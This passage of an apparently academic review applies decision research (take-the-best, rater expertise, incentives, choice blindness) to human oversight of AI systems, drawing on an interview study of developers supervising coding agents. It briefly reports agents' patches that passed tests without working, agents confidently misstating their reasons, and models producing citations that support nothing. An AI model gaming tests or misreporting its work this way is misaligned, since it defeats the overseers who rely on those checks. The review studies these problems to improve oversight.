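The school's main evidence comes from 20 data sets in psychology, economics, biology and sociology. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each rule to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. They compared take-the-best with tallying, multiple regression and Minimalist. Multiple regression estimates the best weight for every cue, while Minimalist works like take-the-best but looks up cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages.

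| Rule | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at fitting cases it had already seen, but it lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. This left take-the-best only three points ahead on new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that, at talks given at the time, experienced decision theorists guessed it would do five to ten points worse than regression, and nobody guessed it would do better.

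Critics objected that regression was a weak benchmark. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other machine-learning methods on the city populations, and found that it did as well as they did with few examples but worse with many. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that this test included the cases the models had learned from, which favours models that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

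Later results are more mixed. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compares a probabilistic version of the rule with logistic regression on four data sets. The heuristic did better on three, but on the fourth, about car mileage, regression did better at every training size except the smallest. Gigerenzer mentions data sets on which simple heuristics matched or beat random forests and support vector machines, two strong machine-learning methods, but such examples don't show how often this happens.

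Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, list three conditions, any one of which ensures that a one-reason rule has no more bias than a weighted sum. The conditions are noncompensatory cues, dominance (where one option is better on every cue), and a looser form of dominance based on running totals. Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 real data sets and found them very common. In the median data set, a one-reason rule did as well as regression in about 90% of cases.

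Together these results refute the claim that a rule that ignores information must perform worse than one that uses it. They are weaker evidence about overseers, because computers ran the rules, the correct answers were known, and none of the tasks involved judging an AI system's output.

### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is an interview study of 17 developers who supervise coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. When interviewed in July and August 2025, all of the developers used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers identified four forms of oversight in the developers' accounts.

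| Form of oversight | When it happens | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before assigning a task | Limited what the agent could do and wrote standing instructions |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Agreed a plan with the agent and split the job into small, testable parts |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glanced at logs and noticed unusually long runs |
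| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections |

The developers seldom monitored agents in real time and talked most about review. They found an agent's code harder to read than their own, there was a lot of it, and each correction could mean reading everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

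- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to him or her a month earlier, and said of the code that every line "looked legit".

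How much developers checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes. We would expect this under the ecological view, since a mistake in a prototype does little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations". They argue that agents will always be too fast and too complex for anyone to check everything, so people can't provide the exhaustive oversight that some call for. One of the researchers first saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. They settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary" after looking again at why developers used them.

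This is an argument for satisficing, but it doesn't establish a less-is-more effect, because nothing in the interviews suggests that developers would make more mistakes if they had time to read all the code. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, so the shortcuts could be unavoidable for developers and still too inaccurate for the job. They also cite earlier work on agents' patches that passed the tests but didn't work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the same habits as a threat, arguing that mental overload pushes people towards quick judgments when oversight calls for slow analysis.

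Cue validity helps separate better shortcuts from worse ones. Passing tests are strong evidence if people wrote the tests and covered the requirements. One developer said that with guaranteed tests, nobody would need to look at the code. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so a pass is weaker evidence. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. If each agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time, the same as one agent's answer alone.

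The sample limits how far these findings extend. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most were at firms with generous budgets for AI tools. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, which partly explains why the forms of oversight follow that order. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, and a quick look at the result covers much less of the work when an agent has a whole project.

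### Changing the environment and teaching better rules

When a shortcut fails, Gigerenzer's school looks for a mismatch between the shortcut and the setting, and tries to change one or the other. Todd and Gigerenzer argue in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that knowing when and how people use particular heuristics makes it easier to design settings that suit them.

On this view, reviewers should see the most valid cues first. People and animals can't always search for cues in order of validity. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a red deer stag deciding whether to fight a rival. He hears the rival's roar first, because sound carries through a forest, then sizes him up as they walk side by side, and learns most only when they lock antlers. A review screen also sets the order of cues, so if it opens with the agent's own summary, reviewers see that first, however valid it is. One developer in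 the interviews estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded confident anyway. A designer could instead open the screen with the results of tests that people wrote.

Gigerenzer uses organ donation to argue for changing the system rather than nudging individuals. Countries that treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out have more potential donors, but a comparison of 35 countries found no difference in actual donations. In Spain, donations rose substantially only after the government paid hospitals for the facilities, organised a transplant network and trained staff to talk to families. By the same reasoning, requiring a person to approve every change will produce more approvals but may not catch more errors.

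Gigerenzer also wants people to learn rules that fit their work. Economists at the Bank of England have worked with members of his group to build fast-and-frugal trees for predicting bank failures, and he has taught doctors to interpret test results as counts of patients. For unfamiliar tasks, where a person doesn't know which cues are best, Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend a different stopping rule, which is to continue until two cues favour the same option. This works well when cues are easy to check. A reviewer who is new to a programming language could follow it by requiring both a passing test and a matching example in the official documentation.

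### Which rule people use, and where it fails

Gigerenzer criticised representativeness as a label that could explain any result, and the same criticism can be made of his own toolbox. If a reviewer who checks one cue is using take-the-best, and a reviewer who checks five is tallying, the theory can describe any behaviour after the fact. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that they are far from fully understanding how people select a heuristic. In experiments where people had to look up cues themselves, Todd and Gigerenzer found some evidence of one-reason rules, especially under time pressure. But many participants seemed to use more complex strategies, or behaved in ways that fitted no category.

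The school can answer that each rule, taken alone, makes definite predictions. In the tax example, take-the-best picks A and tallying picks B, so a set of similar pairs would show which rule a rater was following. Researchers still use the rules in this way. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) includes take-the-best, tallying and a full weighted sum among its baseline theories, and allows for inconsistent choices and occasional guesses. This method can identify the rule a rater used on one task but can't predict which rule the same rater will use on the next, so the objection still has some force.

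The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related problem that take-the-best seems to take little effort only because someone has already ranked the cues. A rater who never finds out which answers were correct has no way to rank the cues. In the 20 data sets, take-the-best's accuracy on new cases fell from 71% to 65% when the cues were in random order, below that of regression. Tallying, which requires only knowing which way each cue points, reached 69% and may be the safer rule for raters who get little feedback.

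A rule that fits one setting may fail in another. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that simple rules cope well with change because they rely on the strongest cues, which tend to last. For example, April brings rain to northern places every year, while the flowers in May depend on many things that vary. But developers train models to produce whatever raters reward, whereas the weather doesn't adapt to forecasters. A reviewer may stop at the first cue that decides a case. If the validity of her top cue then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she will be right in only 60% of the cases it decides, and she won't look at the next cue, which would have been right in 75% of the cases it could separate. To notice the change, she would need to check her rule regularly against cases with known answers.

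Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report that researchers in the school have begun to study how environments arise, instead of taking them as given. At a racetrack, for example, competition among bettors keeps large payouts unlikely, so the size of a payout is a cue to the chance of winning. An account of oversight would likewise need to explain what keeps a citation or a passing test linked to correctness.

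Defenders of ecological rationality can accept all of these failures, because the view doesn't claim that people are usually right. Gigerenzer and Brighton write that a heuristic is "not inherently good or bad", and that its accuracy depends on the environment. If a model can produce citations that support nothing, a rater who still trusts citations is making a mistake on this view too.

Researchers who hold this view risk explaining every failure after the fact as a mismatch between the shortcut and the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged in 2000 that they lacked a well-developed language for describing environments. For a particular rating task, though, researchers could avoid the problem by collecting outputs they already know to be correct or incorrect, measuring the validity of each cue, and predicting which pairs raters will get wrong before anyone rates them.

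## Views that make the answer depend on conditions

A researcher who predicts raters' mistakes from measured cue validities doesn't have to decide first whether people are biased or well adapted. Several writers have tried to avoid that choice by asking when people judge well. The conditions they identify are how the question is worded, who answers it, what that person has had a chance to learn, and how much effort careful thought takes. Each condition suggests a different remedy for the same bad rating.

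### What the two schools agree on

Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that most of the conflict comes from overstatement. They count a claim as core only if it is central to a research programme, plausibly supported by the programme's evidence, and endorsed by its defenders when they are being careful. By that test, the heuristics-and-biases programme claims that people's intuitive judgments break the norms of rationality on many problems involving probability, and that heuristics explain many of these failures. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists, whom the paper treats as one camp, claim that people meet the same norms on many other problems because of mental mechanisms shaped by natural selection. These core claims are compatible, and the paper dismisses the two sides' other claims as rhetoric, including Gigerenzer's remark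 that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality".

They draw their best argument from Gigerenzer's own practical work. He teaches doctors to turn probabilities into counts of patients to improve their diagnoses, which wouldn't need improving if the doctors' earlier answers had been right. Against his frequentist argument, they reply that if single cases have no probabilities, the proper response to a question about the probability of Linda's having a certain job is "Huh?", and a participant who answers with a number has still made a mistake.

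Claims about accuracy also need Dan Sperber's distinction between the proper and actual domains of a mental mechanism. The proper domain is the information the mechanism evolved to process, while the actual domain is everything in a person's present surroundings that can trigger it. Evolutionary psychologists expect accuracy in the proper domain, and researchers in the rival programme make no claims about it. Both sides accept that people make systematic errors in the actual domain. A chatbot's prose can only belong to the actual domain of the mechanisms people use to judge human speakers, so neither school's core claims give a developer grounds to assume that raters will judge it well.

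The agreement helps less when a developer has to choose what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative theory, which sets the standard for evaluating a decision, from a prescriptive theory, which recommends what people should do given that standard and their abilities. For example, Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic but don't explain how to teach it to children. Samuels and his co-authors show that the two schools often apply the same standard, but not that the schools would recommend the same remedy.

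Suppose a developer's raters choose the worse answer in 30% of pairs, and the developer can afford to rewrite the rating form or hire specialists, but not both. If confusing questions cause a tenth of the errors, a perfect form would lower the error rate only to 27%. If they cause four fifths, it would lower the rate to 6%. Both schools' positions fit either case, since each claims only that "many" judgments go wrong or right. The developer needs an explanation of the errors to tell which case applies, and Samuels and his co-authors list the adequacy of such explanations among the disputes they leave unresolved.

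### Differences between people

Keith Stanovich sorts the participants in the debate by how they explain the gap between people's answers and the norm. Panglossians think that people reason as they should, and that the gap appears because the experimenter chose the wrong norm, the participants understood the question differently, or their attention slipped. Apologists accept that the gap is real but attribute it to limits on memory and processing, so they don't call it irrational. Meliorists, including Stanovich, think people could often reason better than they do. According to a Quillette article about Steven Pinker's book on rationality, Meliorists have the most reason to try to improve people's thinking, while Apologists would rather present information in a form that suits the mind. Gigerenzer is partly a Panglossian, because he attacks the norms, and partly an Apologist, because he presents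 statistics as counts of patients to make them easier to understand.

Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence in how people differ, which most of the debate had ignored in favour of the typical answer. If errors were momentary lapses, a student's mistakes on one kind of problem would not predict mistakes on another. In two experiments, with about 180 and more than 500 university students, scores on several of the classic tasks correlated at roughly 0.25 to 0.40, so some people avoid bias more reliably than others.

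They then compared performance with scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The correlation was strongest for belief bias, which they tested with arguments such as "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." It was 0.47 in the first experiment and 0.41 in the second. For outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, it was only about 0.17. A combined score on all seven tasks in the second experiment correlated with the SAT at 0.55, so ability accounted for about 30% of the variation. Some students with modest SAT scores still gave the standard answers, which suggests that limited capacity explains only part of the gap.

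The same method can test whether a norm is right. Paul Slovic and Tversky had proposed that people who understand a problem better should move towards the right answer, so a textbook answer gains support if more able or better-informed people favour it. But when Slovic and Tversky explained the arguments on both sides of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people did not move towards the textbook answer. This gives some support to critics who say that psychologists apply norms too readily.

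These findings support Irving and colleagues' suggestion that developers give some judges more weight than others, but they also show its limits. Suppose a developer hires only the top fifth of applicants on a general ability test. If scores follow a normal distribution, the new judges will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that test. If the students' correlations also hold for applicants, the new judges will be about 0.66 standard deviations better than average at resisting belief bias and 0.24 better at resisting outcome bias. They will be hardly any better at knowing how often they are right, because Stanovich and West found almost no link between ability and overconfidence. Testing applicants on the actual job, using cases with known answers, would directly measure how well they resist bias and how well they know how often they are right.

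Selection can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and a correlation with ability doesn't show that training would help. Some separate evidence supports the Meliorists here, from other experiments in which people who had to spend longer on a choice, or give reasons for it, were less easily swayed by how the options were worded.

### Regular environments and good feedback

Even an able overseer may have had no way to learn the job. Kahneman examined this problem with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. Klein belongs to a research tradition called naturalistic decision making, which is separate from Gigerenzer's school but shares its doubts about laboratory puzzles. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein reported that they had expected to disagree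 but mostly agreed.

Klein had found that fire commanders rarely compare options. A commander thinks of one plausible plan, imagines how it would unfold, and adopts it if it seems to work. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they knew, but careful interviews revealed the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein follow Simon in treating such intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something the expert has stored in memory. They conclude that it deserves trust only under two conditions:

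- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between things a person could observe and what happens next.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those links, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

An environment can be regular and still uncertain. In poker, people can learn to play well, which improves their odds without guaranteeing that they win any one hand. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, regularity. In Tetlock's study of such forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible.

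A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because it depends largely on how consistent the evidence is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. This is a problem for AISI's proposal to give confident ratings more weight. Kahneman and Klein would instead consider the task and how the rater learned it.

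They also warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional is skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others. James Shanteau's review of the professions found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

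### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives meteorology as Hogarth's example of a kind environment, since meteorologists know a lot about how weather systems develop and have plenty of current information to forecast from.

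Kahneman and Klein retell Robin Hogarth's most striking example of a wicked environment, one where people are likely to learn wrong intuitions. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and each case seemed to confirm his skill.

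A rating platform can create a milder version of this trap if it scores raters by how often they agree with the majority. On questions that most people get wrong, a rater who gives the right answer loses points, and one who learns from the feedback will start to make the common mistake. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, argues that engineers must build kind systems. For a rating platform, that would mean scoring raters against independently established answers.

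### The two conditions in four oversight jobs

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss overseeing AI systems, so most of the table below is their reasoning applied to jobs they never studied. Each cell indicates whether it rests on evidence or inference.

| Job | Valid cues to good work | Opportunity to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd rating | Inference: good for everyday requests, poor where raters can't check the facts | Inference: poor, unless raters soon learn which answers were correct |
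| Expert rating | Evidence from related professions: good for some of an expert's tasks, poor for others | Inference: often good in the expert's usual job, poor in the rating job |
| Debate judging | Inference: good only if false claims are easier to expose than to defend | Inference: good in practice debates with known answers, absent in most real ones |
| Code review | Inference: good where independent tests cover the requirements | Evidence from interviews: quick results from running tests. Inference: slow or no feedback on faults that tests miss |

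The evidence on expert rating comes from Shanteau, who found that physicians, nurses and auditors do well at only some of their tasks. A cardiologist who rates medical answers may judge treatment plans well but have no special skill at spotting invented citations. Court judges performed poorly in Shanteau's review, which is discouraging for debate because they, like debate judges, hear two sides argue and often never find out who was right. But the comparison is loose, since a developer can train debate judges on hundreds of questions with known answers, which courts cannot do.

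Code review comes closest to meeting both conditions, but only for ordinary faults. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied ran tests as part of their reviews, and a failed test gives quick and fairly clear feedback, whereas a security hole may stay hidden for years. A reviewer who has learned to catch everyday bugs may feel just as sure about security, much like the auditor who is good with accounts but poor at detecting fraud. Reviewers could easily adopt the premortem, an exercise Kahneman and Klein recommend against overconfidence. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

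### Where a formula does better than a person

When the conditions aren't met, the heuristics-and-biases tradition usually recommends replacing the person with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professionals. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in eight, and the rest showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have the advantage when cues are either weak or almost perfect. People apply weak cues less consistently than a formula does, and when cues are almost perfect, people still make mistakes because their attention occasionally lapses.

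A model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because it is more consistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from a personality test, then used statistics to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. A reward model is also a model of human judges, so it might likewise be more accurate than a typical rater. But it would gain this accuracy by removing inconsistency, so errors that the raters share would remain.

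Formulas have requirements too, and Kahneman and Klein mention a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The fuzzy research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues lack a reliable measure of success, which both reviewers would need to learn from their judgments and developers would need to fit a formula.

### The cost of careful rating

Even a well-trained rater in a kind environment may choose to hurry. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the standard theory of rational choice has trouble accounting for the effort that thinking takes. In his example, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory says that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to calculate it first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

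Resource-rational analysis includes this cost in the standard itself. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises expected utility minus the expected cost of using it. In simplified notation,

h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h] }

Here h is any heuristic the person's brain can carry out, and u(result) is the value of the judgment it leads to. The cost depends on the time the heuristic takes (t), the mental resources it uses (ρ), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere (λ). Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already found good solutions to most everyday problems, so people don't have to solve this equation in their heads.

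Lieder and Griffiths's formula states the Apologist position mathematically. It doesn't depend on Gigerenzer's less-is-more effects, because a shortcut can be worth taking for the effort it saves, even if it loses some accuracy. Their second version of the formula, in which the person has only limited information about the environment, allows for less-is-more effects.

In the formula, the value of the result is its value to the person doing the thinking. For a rater, that value may have little to do with whether the rating is correct. For example, a rater whose time is worth 25 cents a minute might earn 50 cents for each comparison, whatever the answer, while the developer values each correct rating at $20.

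| | Quick look | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Chance of a correct rating | 65% | 90% |
| Payoff to the rater: fee minus cost of time | $0.25 | −$1.00 |
| Payoff to the system: value of the rating minus cost of time | $12.75 | $16.50 |

A quick look is best for the rater, although a careful check would be better for the system. The developer could instead spend the same time on quick looks by several raters. If their errors are independent, the majority answer from five quick looks would be correct about 76% of the time, which is still below the 90% for a careful check. If the raters all make the same errors, the majority is correct 65% of the time, the same as a single quick look.

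Reminding raters to be careful would not change these payoffs, but a bonus for correct ratings would. The bonus would have to exceed $5 to make the careful check worthwhile, because the check takes five more minutes and raises accuracy by only 25 percentage points. A developer who knew every correct answer wouldn't need raters, so in practice the bonus can apply only to a hidden sample of items with known answers, often called golden questions. If one item in ten is a golden question, the bonus would have to exceed $50 for each one, and probably more for raters who dislike risk.

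Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another whose effort it can't directly control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the rater as choosing a level of quality by weighing pay against effort, and assumes that each further gain in quality takes more effort than the last. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the company would ideally set both the contract and the quality of the work, but it controls only the contract. Both models assume that raters weigh pay against effort, and real raters may be more conscientious. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people earned points for judging quickly and accurately which way most of a set of dots were moving. The participants gathered more evidence before answering than they would have under the strategy that earned the most points per second.

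The main objection to resource rationality is that a theorist can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable costs. The method is somewhat open to this objection, because researchers are supposed to revise their assumptions about costs when a prediction fails. But in the dot experiments the costs were fixed in advance, so the theory made a definite prediction, and people departed from it. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the approach as a way to build models, not as a new standard for judging people.

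### Telling the explanations apart

A developer could test which of these explanations fits a particular group of raters by changing one thing at a time. If the main problem is that raters don't find the effort worthwhile, a bonus for accuracy should reduce errors on the first day. If they lack feedback, the bonus will do little, and errors should fall gradually once raters see the correct answers. If the instructions are confusing, rewriting them at the same pay should reduce errors immediately. If some raters are better at this kind of work than others, the same people should do best from one task to the next, whatever the pay or the wording.

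More than one explanation may be true, and the remedies may depend on each other. Raters with no reason to care about accuracy may ignore even excellent feedback, and well-paid raters can't learn from results they never see. If errors stay high after all of these changes, the outputs may contain no valid cues that a person could learn in the time available, in which case the developer will need another way to check them.

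## What counts as a rater's error, and whether training can correct for it

To compare error rates in this way, a developer first has to decide what counts as an error. That is easy when raters say which of two answers gives the right boiling point for ethanol, and much harder when they say which of two condolence messages they prefer. Reward models learn from both kinds of rating. The two schools judge people by different norms, so they agree on what counts as an error in the first case but not in the second.

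### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for human judgment. Coherence is agreement among a person's own judgments, and correspondence is agreement between a judgment and the fact it is about. Polonioli (2015) recounts in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction* that Hammond took the heuristics-and-biases programme as the main example of research on coherence and Brunswik's work as the main example of research on correspondence. The Linda problem tests coherence, while counting how often raters pick the correct answer tests correspondence.

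People can meet the standard of coherence and fail that of accuracy, or the reverse. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent but dangerously wrong. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV is the cause and a 1% chance that it isn't has incoherent beliefs that are much closer to the truth. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, and measured how coherent and how accurate their beliefs were. The two had zero correlation, and the economist with the most coherent beliefs had the least accurate ones.

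The most accurate forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament also did better than others on tests of logical coherence, and giving more weight to coherent forecasters has made combined forecasts more accurate. Coherence can therefore be a useful sign of accuracy on some tasks, though not a guarantee.

Arkes and his co-authors also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. One form of incoherence is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one lottery ticket over another but puts a higher price on the ticket they turned down. Only four of the 1,036 articles they found tested whether people lost money this way, and in those studies losing money mostly led people to stop or limit their losses. In one, reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trades that exploited them. Arkes and his co-authors acknowledge that there may be little evidence only because few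 researchers have looked. Raters lose nothing by contradicting themselves, so they can't learn from such losses.

Developers have a practical reason to want coherent ratings, whatever they think of coherence as a norm. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model learns no ranking among them, however strong and repeatable the preferences are.

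### Facts, expert assessments and preferences

The meaning of "bias" depends on what the developer asks the rater.

| Type of question | Example | Available standard | What "bias" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Which answer gives the correct dose? | A reference work or a test | A shared tendency to pick wrong answers |
| Expert assessment | Which treatment plan is better? | Later results, or a panel of specialists | A shared departure from that standard, if the standard is sound |
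| Preference | Which reply do you prefer? | The rater's other choices, or a goal that someone supplies | Disputed |

Both schools accept that a rater who picks a long wrong answer over a short right one has made a mistake, though they might disagree about the cause.

Errors in expert assessments are harder to identify because results often arrive late or never, and a panel of specialists can all make the same mistake. Some disagreements are also about values. Two oncologists may make the same predictions about a treatment but rate it differently because one cares more about side effects.

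The main dispute is about preferences. Some psychologists argue that correspondence can't apply to them, since a preference is neither true nor false. Polonioli answers that a preference can still serve a person's goals well or badly, and suggests replacing Hammond's distinction with one between following rules and achieving goals. A definition from Gigerenzer's school, which Dusi quotes in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, has the same consequence. Under that definition, a mental process is ecologically rational in an environment if it does better than an alternative on some criterion. A developer who asks raters only "Which do you prefer?" gives them no criterion, but could instead ask which message a grieving person would find more comforting a week later, and check the ratings against what grieving people say.

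A researcher in the heuristics-and-biases programme can still test preferences for coherence. If a rater chooses the shorter of two replies but switches to the longer one when a third reply appears, the rater has broken a standard rule of consistent choice. Arkes and his co-authors object with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest breaks the same rule, but for the sensible reason of good manners. The rater might also have had a good reason to switch, such as learning from the third reply that the shorter one left out something important. Arkes and his co-authors conclude that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are rational without a theory of that person's values or strategies.

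### Ratings without a settled preference

Testing a preference for coherence assumes that the rater has one. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same is true of many ratings. They place ratings on a scale according to how much each reveals about the rater's values, and distinguish four types:

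- A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the rater has no opinion and answers only to complete the task.
- A constructed preference reveals a little. The rater forms it on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context.
- A measurement artefact, such as a score from someone who misread the task, reveals nothing either.
- A genuine preference reveals the most, because it stays much the same when the question returns or the wording changes.

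The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers took pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

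The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. In four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms.

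In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, a person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored a chatbot's routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have a preference about. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called that a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The classification therefore depends on how the researchers read the content, and it covers only ratings they had already found inconsistent.

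In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.19 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the difference between two groups of raters, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of this filtering. If the groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

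These results show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show which raters are right. A rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 will look very consistent, because scores that close to the top of the scale can't differ much. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores, even if those scores are no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

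### Raters who accept a swapped choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces and then explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the swaps.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to AI training. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses, and after ten of the comparisons they explained their choice while seeing only one response. In four of those ten cases, they saw the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

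Some participants' explanations suggest that they remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the response the participant had chosen. In 21%, it matched the one they had rejected, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it says Lucifer is a planet.

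Wu sees these results as evidence that raters construct their preferences as they go. But the participants had already chosen when the swap took place, and Wu didn't test whether they would choose the same way again. Someone may pick an answer for a good reason and forget a minute later which answer they picked. Rating platforms also often keep both responses on screen and don't usually ask for an explanation. The experiment is stronger evidence against using written explanations to check ratings, because people can give a plausible reason for either answer.

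To see how much unstable ratings might matter, Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy would hardly notice. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers is more sensitive. For the small model, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger model, when about 33% were. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs of answers nearly eliminated the gap, while reversing the same number on the clearest pairs did little damage. Raters with no settled preference are likely to be least stable on close pairs, where wrong labels do the most harm.

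### What the standard choice model leaves out

Developers usually treat a rater's mistakes as random. The standard choice model adds one number to the formula that reward models use:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the value of each answer, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the rater chooses the better answer. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight written with the same letter. If A is worth one point more than B, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A when β is 1 and a 95% chance when β is 3. When β is 0, the rater chooses at random.

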